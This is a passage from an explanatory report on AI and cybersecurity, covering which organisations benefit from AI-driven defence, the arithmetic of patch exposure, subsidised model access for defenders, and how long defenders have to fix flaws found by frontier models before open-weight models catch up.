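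OpenAI warns that the owner of an unpatched machine should assume that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on it can take full control. Hardening the machine raises the attacker's cost only modestly. On an adapted version of a hardened kernel, OpenAI's agents built 21 such exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, 23% more than on the ordinary kernel.

### Which organisations benefit?

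The electricity company in the enablement example may gain a lot from AI defence. It can pay for security staff who scan its systems, act on the results and install patches promptly. It also has more to lose, so developers have prioritised operators of critical systems for access to their best models. Its weak point is old industrial equipment that it can't easily update. The company also depends on suppliers to fix flaws in their products, like the two that GPT-6 Cyber found in engineering software for power plants.

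The dental practice in the autonomy example has nobody to do this work. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that the benefits of greater investment in defence depend on companies making that investment. If the defender invests nothing, the attacker gains an advantage by investing even a little.

A patch can make things worse for organisations that don't install it. Suppose 10,000 practices use booking software with an undiscovered flaw, and attackers have a 5% chance of finding it. On average, 500 practices are exposed. Now suppose the maker publishes a patch and 90% of practices install it. If attackers work out an exploit from the patch, the other 1,000 practices are exposed, twice the earlier average.

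If AI raises the attackers' own chance of finding the flaw to 50%, the average without a patch is 5,000, so publishing a patch is clearly better. AI therefore strengthens the case for finding and fixing flaws, even though practices that don't update are still worse off than if nobody had published a patch.

AI could also make basic security much cheaper. Brockman asked a publicly available OpenAI model to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. A dental practice could try the same, but Brockman knew what to ask for and owned everything that needed changing, whereas the practice can't rewrite its supplier's booking software.

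OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups including local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks and open-source maintainers. This should help some poorly funded defenders, including the small water and energy companies that Meserole worried about. Ordinary small businesses aren't on the list and would benefit mainly through better software from their suppliers, but only if they install the updates.

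The difference matters for Google's reasoning about stolen weights. Automated defence is more likely to limit the damage to well-funded victims than to the poorly defended organisations that Google's original autonomy level was about. Even well-funded defenders need time to respond, while a thief could use a stolen model immediately.

### How long is the defender's window?

In its April 2026 cybersecurity plan, OpenAI set the goal of turning defenders' temporary lead into a lasting advantage. *The Defender's Window*, a report from the security consultancy LRQA, estimates that this lead will last 12 to 18 months from early 2026.

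AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so open-weight models should have matched it roughly between August and November. From April to November, according to the ledger, open-source maintainers fixed 217 of the 4,866 flaws that Anthropic sent them.

Even by the dashboard's higher count, maintainers had fixed only 421 of the 4,866 reported vulnerabilities by early September, up from 97 in May. At that rate, about three a day, they would need about four years to fix the rest, even if they received no more reports. Some of the reports are duplicates or mistakes, but Anthropic is still adding new ones.

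Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Anthropic says business customers used one of its security tools to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 100 a day. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix and Anthropic doesn't say how many companies took part. But they suggest a few months may be long enough for a company like Mozilla, which controls its own code and updates, and far too short for volunteers with a long backlog of reports.

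Each better model also reopens the window, as the repeated searches of Firefox showed. If open-weight models match GPT-6 Cyber after the same delay, defenders have until roughly March to June 2027 to deal with the flaws it can find, and they would have to fix most of them while still working through the backlog from Mythos.

Automation could speed up the fixing too. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "Defense Factory" that continuously finds, checks and repairs flaws in the company's own systems. OpenAI can approve and install those repairs itself. For Linux, it can write a patch within days, but the maintainers still have to accept it and millions of owners have to install it.
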